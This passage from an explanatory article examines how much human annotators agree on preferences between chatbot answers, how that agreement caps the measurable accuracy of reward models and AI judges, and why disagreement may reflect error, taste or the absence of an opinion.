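$$\tfrac{2}{3}R < 0.1\,(1-R)$$

which holds for *R* below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random models started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only when it is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fall short of that. For one set of AI-generated videos, human alpha was 0.04.

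### How often people prefer the same answer

Agreement on preferences varies with the people and the task. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of chatbot answers, which the paper contrasts with 60% to 75% elsewhere. People with similar backgrounds may well agree more often.

For a choice between two answers, human agreement limits a reward model's accuracy more tightly than the square-root rule does. If two people agree with probability *a*, the algebra that turned self-agreement into a slip rate also gives the share *q* of people who prefer the more popular answer:

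$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

This is the ceiling if every pair of answers is equally contested. If some pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly, the ceiling drops to *a* itself. A test set with one person's choice per pair falls somewhere between:

| Two people agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
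| 80% | 80% | 89% |

*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which people had picked a winner. The better one, a proprietary model, predicted the winner on 74% of coding pairs, 88% of mathematics pairs and 74% of general pairs. The 74% may be near the ceiling or more than ten points below it, depending on how often people would agree on those pairs. The public model scored 57% on coding, which noise does not explain, because the proprietary model did far better on the same pairs.

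People do not always repeat their own preferences either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. By the formula above, even a model that knew each person's usual choice would match at most about 85% of the strong preferences and 71% of the slight ones. These limits would be higher if some participants switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The paper tested its models only on the strong preferences.

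### Error, taste or no opinion

More annotators per pair will reveal the better answer if disagreement is mostly error, but if it comes from differing tastes, a majority vote hides a real split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two large preference datasets. The paper left out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference.

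Three of the researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and either could suit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differing tastes, not annotator mistakes, explain most disagreements. However, the causes are the researchers' own judgments, and they agreed with each other moderately, with kappas just under 0.6.

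Reward models trained on majority votes reflect annotator disagreement poorly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on combined votes cannot tell a unanimous pair from an even split. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, one leading reward model gave its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 76%. Training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer made it better at spotting disputed pairs.

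Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of training chatbots with a reward model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object that taste and error are not the only possibilities. Decades of survey research show that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Such answers may be neither slips nor reflections of lasting values. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from ratings of harmful content, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, so this figure may overstate the effect of inconsistency.

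Repeating questions would identify some of these answers but miss another problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so each can be consistent while answering a different question. Clearer instructions would help, whereas a personalised reward model would learn the misunderstanding as a preference.

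An overall result can also hide real differences between groups. Omar and colleagues applied their test to ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Good enough to replace a rater, or too noisy to tell?

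A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may be able to replace a rater. It is a sound and cheaper substitute if a team would otherwise hire one more person from the same pool and the pool's labels are reasonably consistent. *EUDAIMONIA* supports this. People agreed with each other on 88.9% of labels (kappa 0.76), and the judge came within about two points of that.

The same result can also mean that the labels are too noisy to tell a good judge from a bad one. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if two doctors disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, a coin toss will always match one of them. On a two-way choice with equally popular options, the videos' alpha of 0.04 would mean that two people agree 52% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 5,000 pairs to tell a judge that matches people 52% of the time from one that guesses. At 89% agreement, about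 ten items would be enough.

The more human agreement exceeds chance, the more plausible it is that a judge's shortfall comes from its own errors rather than from noise in the labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 AI responses correlated at 0.967 on average, so noise could hardly explain a large gap between their ratings and a judge's.

Most datasets fall between these extremes, and for those a second group of people can help. As with the three extra radiologists in the chest X-ray study, the way the items are grouped gives neither this group nor the judge an advantage. If the judge does as well as this group on the items where the panel agreed, it has passed a test that a guesser would fail. The test can't detect any biases that the judge and the people share, as Bavaresco and colleagues warn.
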